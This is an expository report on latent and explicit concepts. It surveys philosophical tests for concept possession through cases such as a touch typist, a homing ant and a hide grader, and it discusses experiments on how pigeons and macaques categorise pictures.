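# Latent and explicit concepts: whether an unnamed skill is a concept, and how shared words stabilise it

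## What are latent and explicit concepts?

A latent concept is a distinction that consistently guides what a person, an animal or a trained network does, although they have no word for it and cannot state it. An explicit concept is a distinction they can name or state, and can use in reasoning. Philosophers, psychologists, linguists and researchers on neural networks all use some version of this contrast, often under the names "implicit" and "explicit", but they define it differently. They also disagree about whether a latent concept is a concept at all or only a skill. This report uses the term without assuming either view.

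A practised touch typist, for example, hits the right keys quickly without looking, yet cannot recite the layout. *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013) describes skilled typists' explicit knowledge of key locations as incomplete and inaccurate. Vanderbilt University (2013) reported that when typists filled in a blank keyboard, they placed an average of 17 letters correctly for a layout they had recently learned, and about as many for the ordinary one.

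In standard touch typing, the left index finger types R, T, F, G, V and B. A *category* is a set of things that someone treats alike, whether by naming, sorting or acting. These six letters form a category because the typist uses the same finger for all of them. A *label* is a word or sign that people regularly use to refer to a category. Typing teachers use the label "home row" for the middle row of letters, but the six left-index letters have no everyday label.

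A *representation* is harder to define. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, under which a state represents a property if it carries information about that property and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because smoke has no such function. By this definition, something in the typist's nervous system presumably represents the position of the R key.

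The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a *concept* as a representation that refers to things in the world and can be recombined with others in deliberate, conscious thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either again in another thought. Some representations sort things without being concepts in this sense. English speakers can hear a categorical difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without having a representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. Researchers who study animals often use a less demanding definition, and many ask whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category. Even the encyclopedia's stricter definition does not require a concept to have a word, and the encyclopedia says that people seem to have concepts they cannot readily express in language.

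A *conception* is the information that a thinker associates with a concept, including typical features, remembered examples and beliefs about causes. A hunter and a pet owner may share the concept of a bird but associate different information with it. Psychologists have often used "concept" to mean a conception, and some apparent disagreements about concepts come from using the word in both senses.

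### Three accounts of what a concept is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views of what concepts are: mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects. The question about the typist's six letters means something different under each view.

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations. Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and concludes that Dave is taller than Ben. On this view, her concepts are the smaller representations that make up these beliefs, which represent the three people and the relation "taller than". The main argument for the view is that a finite stock of recombinable parts would explain how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts, and how a physical process in the brain can also be a rational inference. Daniel Dennett objected that people believe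 many things they have never represented, for example that zebras do not wear overcoats in the wild. He added that it can be sensible to describe a chess computer as thinking that it should get its queen out early, although its program contains no representation with that content. On the representational view, whether the typist has a concept of the six-letter set depends on the typist's mental representations. There might be a single representation of the set or six separate links from letters to movements, and the typing would look the same either way.

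Philosophers who identify concepts with abilities are mostly sceptical about mental representations. On their view, the concept CAT might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett argued that an inner symbol explains nothing, because we would still have to explain what the thinker's understanding of that symbol consists in, and so on without end. Critics reply that the ability view has trouble accounting for the unlimited range of thought, and that the abilities themselves need explaining, which may well require representations. An ability view need not count every reliable skill as a concept. The CAT example requires drawing inferences about cats as well as telling them from other things, but a typist who sends the right finger to six keys need not infer anything about the keys.

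The third view is that concepts are abstract objects, usually *senses* as Gottlob Frege used the term, meaning ways of thinking about a thing rather than the thing itself. George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same man, but this can be news to someone, so the two names have different senses. Christopher Peacocke turns this into a test, on which two concepts differ if swapping one for the other can change an uninformative thought into an informative one. By that test, "letter struck by the left index finger" and "letter that is R, T, F, G, V or B" express different concepts, although they pick out the same letters and the typist's finger movements fit both equally well. Peacocke also argues that there can be concepts no human being will ever acquire, which makes little sense if a concept is something in a mind. Those who think concepts are mental representations reply that a *type* of representation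 can exist without any instance of it, just as a type of word can exist before anyone has uttered it. They also ask how thinkers can have access to senses, since abstract objects cause nothing and "grasping" a sense is only a metaphor for the relation that needs explaining.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the dispute can be ended by calling the three things concepts₁, concepts₂ and concepts₃, since the same trick would turn a disagreement between rival moral theories into a mere choice between "good₁" and "good₂". The views can be combined, though, since a philosopher can hold that concepts are mental representations and sort those representations by the senses they express.

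### What "explicit" means

Knowledge may be explicit because a person can put it into words, because they can become conscious of it, or because the system that holds it can use it without further computation. Writers often merge the first two. In *Knowledge of Grammar and Concept Possession*, Barrios counts a content as explicit if it is accessible to consciousness, and takes the ability to report, verbalise or reflect on it as the sign of that access. This rule is workable, though a person may be conscious of something they lack the words for.

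The computational meaning of "explicit" goes back to Kirsh's *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990). A reader sees at once which number the numeral "5" stands for. "The fifth root of 3125" stands for the same number, but less explicitly for most readers, because they have to calculate it. On this approach explicitness comes in degrees and depends on the reader as much as on what is written, since someone who has memorised the powers of five needs no calculation.

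The typist's knowledge of the keyboard can fit one of the three meanings without fitting the others. Whatever controls the hands can use the position of R immediately, so the finger reaches the key in a fraction of a second when the typist writes "river". Yet when asked where R is, the same typist may have no idea. Typing the word in the air helps, because the typist feels the left index finger stretch upwards. The typist is then conscious of the location and can show it with a gesture, before finding words such as "top row, fourth from the left". *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010) reports a similar effect. Typists who typed a pair of letters before judging the direction from one key to the other made smaller errors than typists who only imagined the keyboard.

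So information can be available to one part of a system and not to another. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, similarly separates what a system explicitly represents from what its owner explicitly knows. The visual system, for instance, processes much information that never reaches consciousness. Steiner also describes a disagreement over what explicit representation requires. For Jerry Fodor, information is explicit when the form of an internal symbol encodes it, roughly as the form of a written sentence does, regardless of how easily it can be accessed. Kirsh warned against using the written page as the model. Words on a page have a definite place and a determinate meaning, keep that meaning when moved, and are directly intelligible to readers of the language. It is doubtful that mental representations have all four properties.

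Steiner thinks that definitions based on access are too broad, because they count information as explicit even when it is stored unused in a network's connections, as long as the network could readily use it. He instead requires a distinct, currently active structure whose function is to carry that one content. This structure may be spread over many neurons and share some of them with other structures. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) defends a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

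Researchers also disagree about whether explicit representations are always conscious. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, propose that conscious experience is the explicit representation of information in the brain's networks. A commentary on their article, *Neural activation, information, and phenomenal consciousness* (1999), replies that unconscious representations can be explicit too, in the sense that they are well formed and affect processing.

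Dennett instead distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation, which Spitzer explains with a donkey and a pocket calculator. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" represents both statements *explicitly*, and represents "Eeyore has ears" *implicitly*, because that follows logically from them. A pocket calculator represents arithmetic *tacitly*, because its engineers built its circuits to conform to arithmetic. It gives "4" for "2 + 2" without looking up a stored rule or deriving the answer from stored statements. A calculator that looked up sums in a stored table would give the same answers, but from explicit representations.

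Dennett therefore uses "implicit" differently from psychologists. A latent concept need not follow from anything its owner has stored as a statement, and the typist's command of the keyboard looks more like the calculator's circuits than like Eeyore's ears. It is also debatable whether tacit representation is representation at all. The philosopher Andy Clark describes how a female cricket finds a singing male using the build of her body and a single special-purpose mechanism, and he sees nothing there worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer counts the same mechanism as a tacit representation of how to find a mate. That standard is generous enough to include many well-adapted mechanisms that nobody would describe as having concepts.

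Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, replace the simple contrast with a series of grades. They start from the idea that a system represents a fact explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate just that fact. Whatever else must hold for the knowledge to be knowledge of that fact, but has no such state of its own, remains implicit. Their example is knowing that the animal in front of one is a cat, and each of the following lines makes something explicit that the line before it left implicit:

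1. "Cat": only the property is explicit.
2. "This is a cat": the particular animal is explicit as well, and so is the fact that the property belongs to it.
3. "It is a fact that this is now a cat": time and factuality are explicit.
4. "It is known that this is a cat": the attitude, here knowledge, is explicit.
5. "I know that this is a cat": the holder of the knowledge is explicit.

Within a single representation, a higher grade requires all the lower ones. For example, a person can't represent that they know a fact without also representing the fact. Dienes and Perner require all five grades for conscious knowledge, or at least the ability to reach them. Verbal report requires less. A speaker has to say something *about* something and distinguish fact from what is still uncertain, because people can't safely take everything they hear as true. In skilled routines such as typing, even this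 can stay implicit. Steiner objects that the starting definition is too loose, because the connection weights of a neural network may also have the function of indicating relations in the world, and if they count as explicit, it is hard to see what would count as implicit.

Dienes and Perner take the lowest grade from a "naming game" that the philosopher P. F. Strawson described, in which a player just calls out "cat" or "dog" as each animal appears. The player uses the label correctly, but the word on its own makes only the property explicit. A label can also leave its basis implicit. For example, someone can know that a neighbour is a bachelor without explicitly representing that he is unmarried.

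### Words and abilities

A person can have either a word for a distinction or the ability to draw it without having the other. In the table, "ability" means reliably treating things according to the distinction, and "word" means a label that this person has, so a term known only to specialists does not count.

| | Has a word for the distinction | Has no word for it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | Someone tells cats from other animals and calls them "cats" | A speaker of English rejects "John's mother likes himself" but has no grammatical term for what is wrong |
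| Lacks the ability | Someone has picked up "tannic" from wine labels but cannot taste which wines are tannic | A distinction beyond human powers, which nobody will ever draw or name |

The sentence about John's mother comes from Barrios. Linguists explain the error by saying that "himself" is an anaphor, an expression that depends on another for its reference, and that neither available phrase can supply that reference. "John" is in the wrong position because it sits inside the phrase "John's mother", and "John's mother" has the wrong gender. Ordinary speakers reject the sentence without knowing any of this. Latent concepts belong in this cell, together with the typist's six letters, and whether they count as concepts depends on the criteria for having a concept.

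The wine drinker may know from reading alone that tannins come largely from grape skins, and may reason correctly about which wines are likely to contain more of them. On the ability view, the drinker has the inferential half of a concept without the discriminating half, while the typist may have only the discriminating half.

The three accounts of concepts differ most plainly about the last cell. For Peacocke, it can contain concepts in the full sense, ones whose conditions no thinker will ever meet. For a defender of mental representations, it contains types of representation with no instance in any mind. If concepts are abilities that thinkers have, the cell contains no concepts.

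## Is a skill without a name a concept?

Philosophers don't agree on a test for having a concept. On the strictest accounts, a creature needs language to have one, while on the most generous, it needs little more than the ability to recognise the same kind of thing again. Three cases help to compare the tests.

English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different sounds, even if they have never thought about either. A desert ant wanders in search of food, then runs back to its nest in a nearly straight line, because it keeps a running estimate of the nest's direction and distance. If someone picks up the ant and puts it down elsewhere, it runs to where the nest would have been and searches there in loops. Finally, imagine a grader in a tannery who sorts hides into a left and a right pile. The grader would sort the same hides the same way again, but has no word for the difference and cannot describe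 it. The tannery's owner has noticed that hides from the left pile crack sooner, but has not told the grader.

### Tests that require language

Donald Davidson held that a creature cannot think unless it interprets the speech of another. On this view, concepts are parts of thoughts such as beliefs, so a creature without beliefs has no concepts. Davidson gave three connected arguments, and Couto (2022) illustrates the first with a dog called Fido. When Fido's owner comes home, Fido wags his tail, and we naturally explain this by saying that Fido believes his owner is home. Suppose the owner is also the President of the USA. A person might believe that the owner is home but not that the President is, and we could find out by asking. Fido's behaviour fits both descriptions equally well, along with countless others, so we have no grounds for picking one as the way he thinks of the matter.

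Davidson's second argument is also a problem for the weaker claim that Fido believes *of* a certain man that he is home, which leaves open how Fido thinks of him. Davidson argues that a belief is about trees only if the believer has many other beliefs about them, for instance that they have leaves and roots and do not fly. No single one of these is required, but without a good number of them there is no reason to call the belief one about trees.

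The third argument is about error. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find none, I am surprised, and part of being surprised is noticing that my belief was false. Davidson concluded that a believer needs the concept of belief, or at least of objective truth. The only way he could see for a creature to acquire it was by communicating with someone else who is responding to the same objects.

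In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies (2015) objects that "the concept of belief" can mean several things in Davidson's argument, and that under each meaning, evidence from animals and young children shows at least one premise to be false. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning partway through, and then the conclusion does not follow. Couto defends Davidson by weakening the conclusion. On this reading, Davidson never denied that dogs think and argued only that we could never confirm it. We can predict what a dog will do by ascribing beliefs to it, but our success would not show that it has them.

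Even on the stronger reading, Davidson requires a language, but not a word for every distinction. The grader speaks a language and can believe that a hide belongs on the left pile. So Davidson's arguments give us strong reason to doubt that the ant has concepts, but hardly any reason to doubt that the grader does.

Robert Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, holds that having a concept means having a practical mastery of its inferential connections to other concepts, a condition that applies to each concept separately. In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, he imagines a parrot that has learned to utter "That's red" in just the circumstances where a person would report something red. The parrot and the person share a *reliable differential responsive disposition*, a tendency to respond to different things in different ways. A lump of iron has one too, since it rusts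 in some surroundings and not in others. But the parrot does not treat "red" as implying "coloured", as following from "scarlet", or as ruling out "green". For Brandom, a person who uses the word also takes on a commitment that others may ask them to justify.

Brandom (2018) makes the same point about a person with a wand whose handle lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". The person finds that doorknobs and cats are grivey and that window shades and dogs are not. They can apply the label perfectly but have no idea what they have learned about a cat by finding that it is grivey. The grader is in much the same position, using their eyes instead of a wand. By Brandom's standard, a name for the left-hand hides would not help the grader, but learning that those hides crack sooner would, because "this one goes left" would then be a reason not to make a saddle out of it.

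A real parrot can do more than Brandom's parrot. In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg (1987) reported that a parrot called Alex answered the questions "What's same?" and "What's different?" about pairs of objects by naming colour, shape or material. To do this, he had to relate his categories to one another, which is still far from giving reasons.

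The best-known objection to Brandom is that he cannot say which inferences a person must master to have a concept. Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, point out that he includes the inference from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon". That inference is good because of the laws of meteorology, and everyone is ignorant of many such laws. If people had to master every good inference in which a concept figures, no human would have any concepts. A traditional answer is that they need to master only the inferences that hold because of meaning, such as from "dog" to "animal". Brandom can't give that answer, because he wants to explain meaning by inference.

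Brandom answers that mastery comes in degrees, so a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does. Fodor and Lepore would rather say that both have the same concept, but the metallurgist knows more about tellurium and so has a richer conception of it. If they are right, learning that left-pile hides crack sooner improves the grader's conception of those hides but can't be what gives the grader a concept of them.

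### Recombining thoughts

Gareth Evans proposed a test in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that mentions neither words nor particular inferences. His *generality constraint* requires thoughts to have parts that the thinker can use again. Let *a* and *b* be individuals that someone can think about, let F and G be properties, and let T(F*a*) mean that the person can think that *a* is F. The constraint is then:

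T(F*a*) and T(G*b*) together imply T(G*a*) and T(F*b*).

It follows that someone who can think about *m* individuals and *n* properties can think *m* × *n* simple thoughts. For example, ten acquaintances and five properties give fifty thoughts. Evans allowed exceptions where a property cannot sensibly apply to a kind of thing, as in the thought that Julius Caesar is a prime number.

We need the constraint because without it we could not say that a thought has parts. Suppose an animal can register "hawk above" and "seed below", but could never register "seed above". Its states then look like a row of warning lights, one for each situation, and nothing in the first light stands for *hawk* as opposed to *above*. The ant uses its estimate of direction and distance to reach the nest, but homing alone is no evidence that it could combine that estimate with anything else.

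Researchers disagree about whether other things insects do would pass. Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions of the constraint, rejects some as ill-motivated and argues that the rest support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, responds to Carruthers's earlier work and argues that honeybees satisfy neither the constraint nor a further condition, which concerns what makes a concept the particular concept it is.

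It is also unclear whether people meet the constraint. One common argument is that human thought must be freely recombinable because we express it in language, which is freely recombinable. Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way to Systematicity*, tries three ways of getting from the sentences to the thoughts and concludes that the step is much harder to justify than it seems. If human thought turned out to have gaps too, the strict version of the constraint would exclude people as well as bees.

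Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, therefore requires less recombination than Evans did, but adds a second condition. A thinker must be able to entertain *many* of the possible combinations, and must be able to do so when the things they are about are absent. Camp adds the second condition because a creature that can think about food only when it sees or smells some cannot work out how to get food that is elsewhere. An animal could meet both conditions without a language.

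Quilty-Dunn denies that having a concept requires this independence from a present stimulus. On this view, concepts are just a kind of representation, and a mind could in principle have them without being able to do anything in particular with them. Quilty-Dunn argues from experimental evidence that perception already represents objects in sentence-like structures, and that these structures develop before a creature can use them in inference. If so, Camp's test shows what a creature can do with its concepts, and a creature that fails it could still have concepts.

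Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug-and-play devices*, uses the same definition as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which ties concepts to deliberate conscious thought and so excludes the skill of hearing /r/ and /l/. Psychologists mostly study concepts by asking people to respond to a stimulus, but Shea thinks it is just as important that people can use concepts to work out what to do when no stimulus is present. A student of phonetics who thinks "/r/ gives some learners trouble" has a concept of /r/ that other listeners may lack, but the student acquired it by studying and may hear the sound no better than they do. The same representation may also occur in unconscious processing, so it counts as a concept if it can be used in deliberate conscious thought, even when it is not being used that way. For animals that cannot deliberate, the usual requirement, according to the encyclopedia,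 is that a representation can play a part in cognition, so whether the ant has a concept depends on what counts as cognition.

The grader seems to pass all these tests easily. They can think "a hide that I would put on the left" and combine this with other thoughts, such as that the owner's boots are made of such a hide, or that there are fewer such hides in winter. But the thought describes the hides by what the grader does with them, and it need not involve the mental state that lets the grader pick them out. A visitor who had watched the grader at work could have the same thought and still be unable to sort hides. So the grader has a concept that applies to the correct hides, but this leaves open whether the mental state they use to sort them is also a concept.

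### Recognising, classifying and noticing mistakes

Philosophers who take concepts to be abilities can more readily count an unnamed skill as a concept. For Hans-Johann Glock, having a concept means being able to classify things deliberately, which takes more than reacting to them differently. Ruth Millikan, in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), focuses on the ability to re-identify something. A child may see the family cat one day, hear it the next and feel it brush past in the dark. If the child recognises the same animal each time, what they learned about it on one occasion is useful on the others. The child can do this without a definition of a cat or a word for one.

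Generous tests for having a concept can easily admit too much. An immune system recognises a virus it has met before and responds faster the second time, but hardly anyone would say that it has a concept of the virus. One could answer that the child gathers many kinds of information about the cat and puts it to many uses, while the immune system does only one thing, but this answer makes the test require more than recognition.

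Colin Allen and Marc Hauser (1991) used ants to draw the line. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest. What they respond to is oleic acid, a substance that forms in the decaying body, and they will also carry out a struggling live ant that someone has dabbed with it. Allen and Hauser concluded that these ants can recognise a dead ant without having a concept of death, since an animal with the concept should be able to respond to quite different kinds of evidence for the same thing. Allen (1999) later proposed that we may attribute a concept of X to an animal when it

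1. systematically discriminates some Xs from things that are not X,
2. can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and
3. can learn from detecting them to discriminate better.

An animal that notices such an error must have some understanding of what an X is apart from the impression that misled it, so Allen's second condition requires more than accuracy. But it is hard to apply. The homing ant's search in loops looks like the detection of an error, but it could equally be the next step in a fixed routine, triggered when the estimated distance reaches zero. To tell which, one would have to check whether the ant's later estimates improve.

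English speakers, however, do catch themselves mishearing "light" as "right", usually because the sentence makes no sense otherwise. Hearing /r/ and /l/ may therefore satisfy Allen's conditions, although it fails Shea's. The grader satisfies Allen's conditions if they sometimes take a hide back from the wrong pile and sort better as a result. The question of what makes a pile wrong, when nobody else sorts hides this way, is a version of the puzzle about following a rule.

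### Two concepts of one category

Piccinini (2009), in *Two Kinds of Concept*, a draft of a later published paper, suggests that the strict and liberal tests are for different things, so there is no need to choose between them. People have both *implicit* and *explicit* concepts, which he and Sam Scott called nonlinguistic and linguistic in a 2006 paper. By "concept" he means a representation that researchers posit to explain abilities such as recognition, naming, inference and understanding language. An implicit concept contains statistical information about a category and perhaps some information about causes, and other animals have such concepts too. An explicit concept can also contain a definition and whatever grammatical information the language faculty needs. Someone who has a word for a category normally has both kinds of concept of it. On this view, the grader already has an implicit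 concept of the left-pile hides and would keep it after learning a name for them.

Piccinini first argues that people have two systems for controlling behaviour, and that either can fail while the other works. Some people can describe how to drive a car but cannot drive one, while touch typists can type but cannot describe how they do it. Certain patients with brain damage learn new skills but cannot recall learning them. At 15 months, infants' gaze suggests some sensitivity to false beliefs, nearly three years before children can answer questions about such beliefs. If both systems use concepts, and each can work without the other, there must be two sets of concepts.

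The argument depends on that "if". Much of the evidence is about skills and memories, and a sceptic can accept all of it and still say that the implicit system's representations are not concepts. Piccinini replies that he keeps the word "concept" because he is explaining what psychologists use it to explain. He also accepts that two sets of concepts might still be of the same kind, just as two libraries might hold the same kind of book.

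His second argument, from language, is supposed to fill this gap. A concept that expresses the meaning of a word must have a form that grammatical rules can apply to, since the speaker has to use the word as a noun or a verb. Language also lets people think about what is absent, merely possible or unobservable, such as black holes, and about things that do not exist, such as fairies. It lets them use definitions, such as that a grandmother is the mother of a parent, and infer from "*x* is above *y*" that *y* is below *x*. Piccinini holds that animals without language can do none of this. He adds that naming need not match sorting by similarity, citing a study in which speakers of three languages named containers differently but sorted them in much the same way.

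In an online discussion of the paper, the philosopher Martin Roth suggested that young children might have an implicit concept of justice, one of Piccinini's examples of an abstract category that requires an explicit concept. Piccinini found this plausible and used "judge", "attorney", "atom" and "parliament" as examples instead. Roth also noted that we may need language to acquire a concept without the concept being linguistic in any important sense. That would explain, without a second kind of concept, why only speakers have the concept of an atom.

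Edouard Machery objects that concepts with words and concepts without them are too similar to be of different kinds, since both show *typicality effects*. People decide faster that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. Similarly, when they have learned to sort meaningless shapes into unnamed categories, they classify typical shapes faster and more accurately than unusual ones.

Piccinini replies that Machery has misunderstood the proposal. On Piccinini's view, people have both an implicit and an explicit concept of birds, and the implicit one can produce the typicality effect just as an implicit concept does for nameless shapes. The similarity would be surprising if people had only one kind of concept for each category. Piccinini leaves open whether explicit concepts might produce such effects too.

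I think the reply works as a defence, but it means typicality effects can't support either side, since both now predict them. Stronger evidence would come from a person who could still define "bird" and reason with the definition, but who no longer found robins easier to classify than penguins. Piccinini could explain this as damage to the implicit concept alone. It would be harder to explain if people had only one concept of birds.

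### Is a skill a kind of knowledge?

We can also ask what the grader knows. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts. He rejected the view that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule or principle. People can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, so on that view they would have to consult another rule first, and so on forever. A boy can learn to play chess correctly by watching others, without ever hearing the rules or being able to state them.

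Ryle distinguished knowing how from mere habit, even when the habit is reliable. Someone acting from habit repeats the same performance each time, while someone with an intelligent skill keeps learning from what they do. Two graders who sort today's hides identically could therefore differ in what they know, and the difference would show when they had to sort a new kind of hide.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is knowledge of facts. On their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of a particular way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. They avoid Ryle's regress by denying that you must think about a fact before using it. People who turn a door handle use their knowledge that this opens the door, without first reciting it to themselves. However, someone who can't ride might watch a cyclist and correctly think "*that* is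 a way for me to do it". Stanley and Williamson therefore add that the rider must think of the way of riding under a *practical mode of presentation*. Critics suspect that this phrase only renames the ability.

Pavese (2021), in *Practical Concepts and Productive Reasoning*, tries to explain what such a way of thinking does. She distinguishes three concepts a person may have of a task such as picking up the phone. The *semantic* concept lets them understand a request to do it, the *observational* concept lets them recognise when someone else is doing it, and the *practical* concept lets them plan how to do it in terms of instructions their own motor system can carry out. Pavese borrows an example from Christopher Peacocke of a person who can make a certain gesture at will but is still surprised to see the shape their hand traces in the air.

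Pavese holds that a representation is a concept only if it can take part in reasoning, so the brain's commands to the muscles are not concepts. The reasoning can be unconscious, and the reasoner need not be able to put it into words. She counts a process as reasoning if it both uses working memory and draws on the person's general knowledge.

Pavese's evidence comes from ideomotor apraxia, a disorder in which a patient may pick up a ringing phone but fail to pick it up on request. The patient understands the request and can recognise the right posture. Pavese thinks such patients have lost the ability to plan the movement, and that planning is less necessary when the phone is ringing. But many neurologists think the patients cannot retrieve a stored motor program at will, in which case the disorder need not involve reasoning. Pavese argues that further evidence from apraxia counts against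 this explanation.

Even if Pavese is right, practical concepts would be concepts of *tasks*. The typist may well have a practical concept of striking R, and the grader may well have one of sorting hides. It does not follow that the typist has a concept of the six letters the left index finger strikes, or that the grader has a concept of the hides on the left.

Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell disagreed about whether skilled action involves concepts at all. In a 2005 address to the American Philosophical Association, Dreyfus argued that experts respond directly to a situation, without concepts or reasons. A chess master can play well at a few seconds a move, which leaves very little time for reasoning. The baseball player Chuck Knoblauch became unable to make the easy throw to first base when he had time to think, but could still make difficult throws in a hurry.

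McDowell replied that people can use concepts without standing back to reflect. If someone interrupts the chess master to ask why the move was good, the master can usually answer, and McDowell takes this as a sign that the master was using concepts in making the move. Knoblauch's trouble shows that detached thought can ruin a skill, but it doesn't show that the skill was free of thought before.

McDowell also counts the content of experience that people have no words for as conceptual in form, because they could single out some aspect of it and name it. By this standard, whether a grader's unnamed skill counts as conceptual depends largely on what the grader notices while sorting. A grader who sees some difference between the hides could name it, but one who notices only that their hand is moving to the left has no such difference to name.

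In the online discussion, Piccinini related his notion of implicit concepts to what Dreyfus called nonconceptual coping. He thought the disagreement was partly about terminology, but he also explains skills by internal representations, which Dreyfus rejects. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, tries to combine McDowell's claim that concepts have a role in bodily skill with Brandom's claim that concepts help to set rational creatures apart. To do this, he treats representation, concepts and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) as abilities that build on one another.

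### Comparing the verdicts

The table applies the tests to the three cases. The exclusion of /r/ and /l/ from deliberate thought comes from the encyclopedia. The other verdicts are this report's, not the philosophers'.

| Test for having a concept | Hearing /r/ and /l/ | The ant's homing | The grader's sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and beliefs | No: hearing a difference is not yet a belief | No, or nobody could ever confirm it | Yes, if the grader believes that a hide belongs on the left |
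| Knowing what follows | No | No | Not until the grader learns something more about those hides |
| Free recombination | No | No sign of it | Unclear: "a hide I would put on the left" recombines, but may be a separate concept |
| Many recombinations, with nothing present to prompt them | No | Doubtful: it works with the nest out of sight, but for one purpose | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Use in deliberate thought | No | No sign of it | Unclear, for the same reason |
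| Deliberate classification | No: it is automatic | No | Yes |
| Re-identification that lets knowledge build up | Arguably: children use it in learning words | Doubtful | Yes, if lessons from one hide carry over to others |
| Noticing errors and learning from them | Arguably | Unclear | Yes, if the grader corrects mistakes and improves |
| Implicit concept | Probably | Doubtful: a direction and a distance are not a category | Yes |
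| Practical concept | No | No sign of it | Of the task, perhaps, but not of the kind of hide |
| Could single out the difference and name it | Yes | No | Only if the grader can find the difference in what they see |

Everyone in these debates agrees that English speakers hear the difference between /r/ and /l/ at once and use it to tell "right" from "light". They can do this without being able to think about the difference. Whether we call this ability a concept doesn't change what we would predict about these speakers, and Shea presents the restriction of concepts to deliberate thought as a stipulation.

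In the discussion with Piccinini, Machery argued that much of the wider dispute also arises because psychologists usually use "concept" to mean a conception, while philosophers use it to mean whatever enables people to have beliefs and desires about a thing as such. Piccinini answered that these are two aspects of one thing and that a complete theory has to explain both.

Davidson and his critics disagree about more than a word, but on Couto's reading no observation of Fido could settle the disagreement. Observation can only partly settle whether someone passes Brandom's test. Someone who grasps what follows from "red" should withdraw the word on learning that the thing is green, and we can check whether they do. But whether this means they have taken on a *commitment* depends partly on whether other people hold them answerable for what they say.

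Recombination makes the clearest difference to behaviour. Ordinary typing cannot show whether the typist has one representation of the six left-index letters or six separate links, but a new task might. Suppose typists learn to press a pedal whenever they type R, T or F. If a single representation covers all six letters and is available for new uses, they should also tend to press the pedal for G, V and B, and more than for Y, H and N, which are nearby but typed with the right index finger. If there are only separate links, we would not expect the habit to spread this way. The letters would have to come too fast for typists to notice which finger was moving and work out the rule, since that could also lead them to press the pedal for G, V and B.

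The tannery could run a similar test by changing the instructions so that thin hides that would normally go on the left now go on the right. A grader who can combine the distinction with thinness should manage this almost at once, but one whose skill is a fixed link from the look of a hide to a hand movement would have to learn the new rule from scratch.

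## What can minds without words categorise?

In 1964, the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland taught pigeons to peck when a photograph showed a person and not to peck when it didn't. The people varied in number, dress and position, and the birds got food only for pecking at the right pictures. When the pigeons saw new photographs, they still mostly pecked at the ones with people. Herrnstein and Loveland took this as evidence that a pigeon can form a concept of a human being.

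The usual worry is that the birds had only learned to discriminate. Their success with new photographs rules out memory for particular pictures, but they could still have been pecking at some mixture of colours and outlines that tends to go with people. Wang explains in *Visual Categorization* why it is hard to tell which rule a learner has picked up. Suppose it is rewarded for putting a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. It may have learned to separate birds from fish, flying animals from swimming ones, or pink things from grey ones. A penguin helps to decide between the first two rules, because it belongs with the flamingo under the first and with the tuna under the second. So experimenters need new cases that the possible rules would sort differently.

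### Rules that monkeys can learn

Wang was commenting on a 2026 experiment by Han Zhang, Gouki Okazawa and colleagues, who tested monkeys on thousands of new cases. Three macaques dragged pictures on a touchscreen into one of two boxes. After each choice the picture reappeared at the correct box, and a correct choice earned juice. Over about 315,000 trials the monkeys had to work out more than ten rules from the rewards, including animate versus inanimate, mammal versus non-mammal, and big versus small objects.

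The monkeys reached about 90% correct on the first set of animate and inanimate pictures in four to six days. For three of the rules, the researchers then trained them on 100 colour photographs and tested them on about 1,500 to 3,600 new ones, each shown only once. The monkeys got 75–93% of the new ones right, and did about as well on kinds of object absent from training as on new pictures of familiar kinds.

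Several controls tested simpler explanations. The monkeys sorted most silhouettes and cartoons correctly, though they should have failed with these if they recognised animals by their faces or skin texture. They could still tell mammals from other animals after the researchers distorted the fur. In another control, the researchers assigned kinds of object to the boxes at random, so that all apples might go left and all horses right. The monkeys learned this more slowly and did worse on new pictures of the same objects, so memory for individual objects can't explain how well they did with the real rules.

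The monkeys had evidently learned something more general than a list of pictures or a single cue, but it is less clear that they had learned anything about being alive. They did badly on a coiled snake, and on a roast chicken that the researchers counted as inanimate. Computer models that used only simple features such as colour and texture classified about 60% of the pictures correctly, while deep neural networks, most of them trained only on images, classified over 90% correctly. A learner can therefore do very well on this test by using complex visual patterns, without knowing that animals breathe or die.

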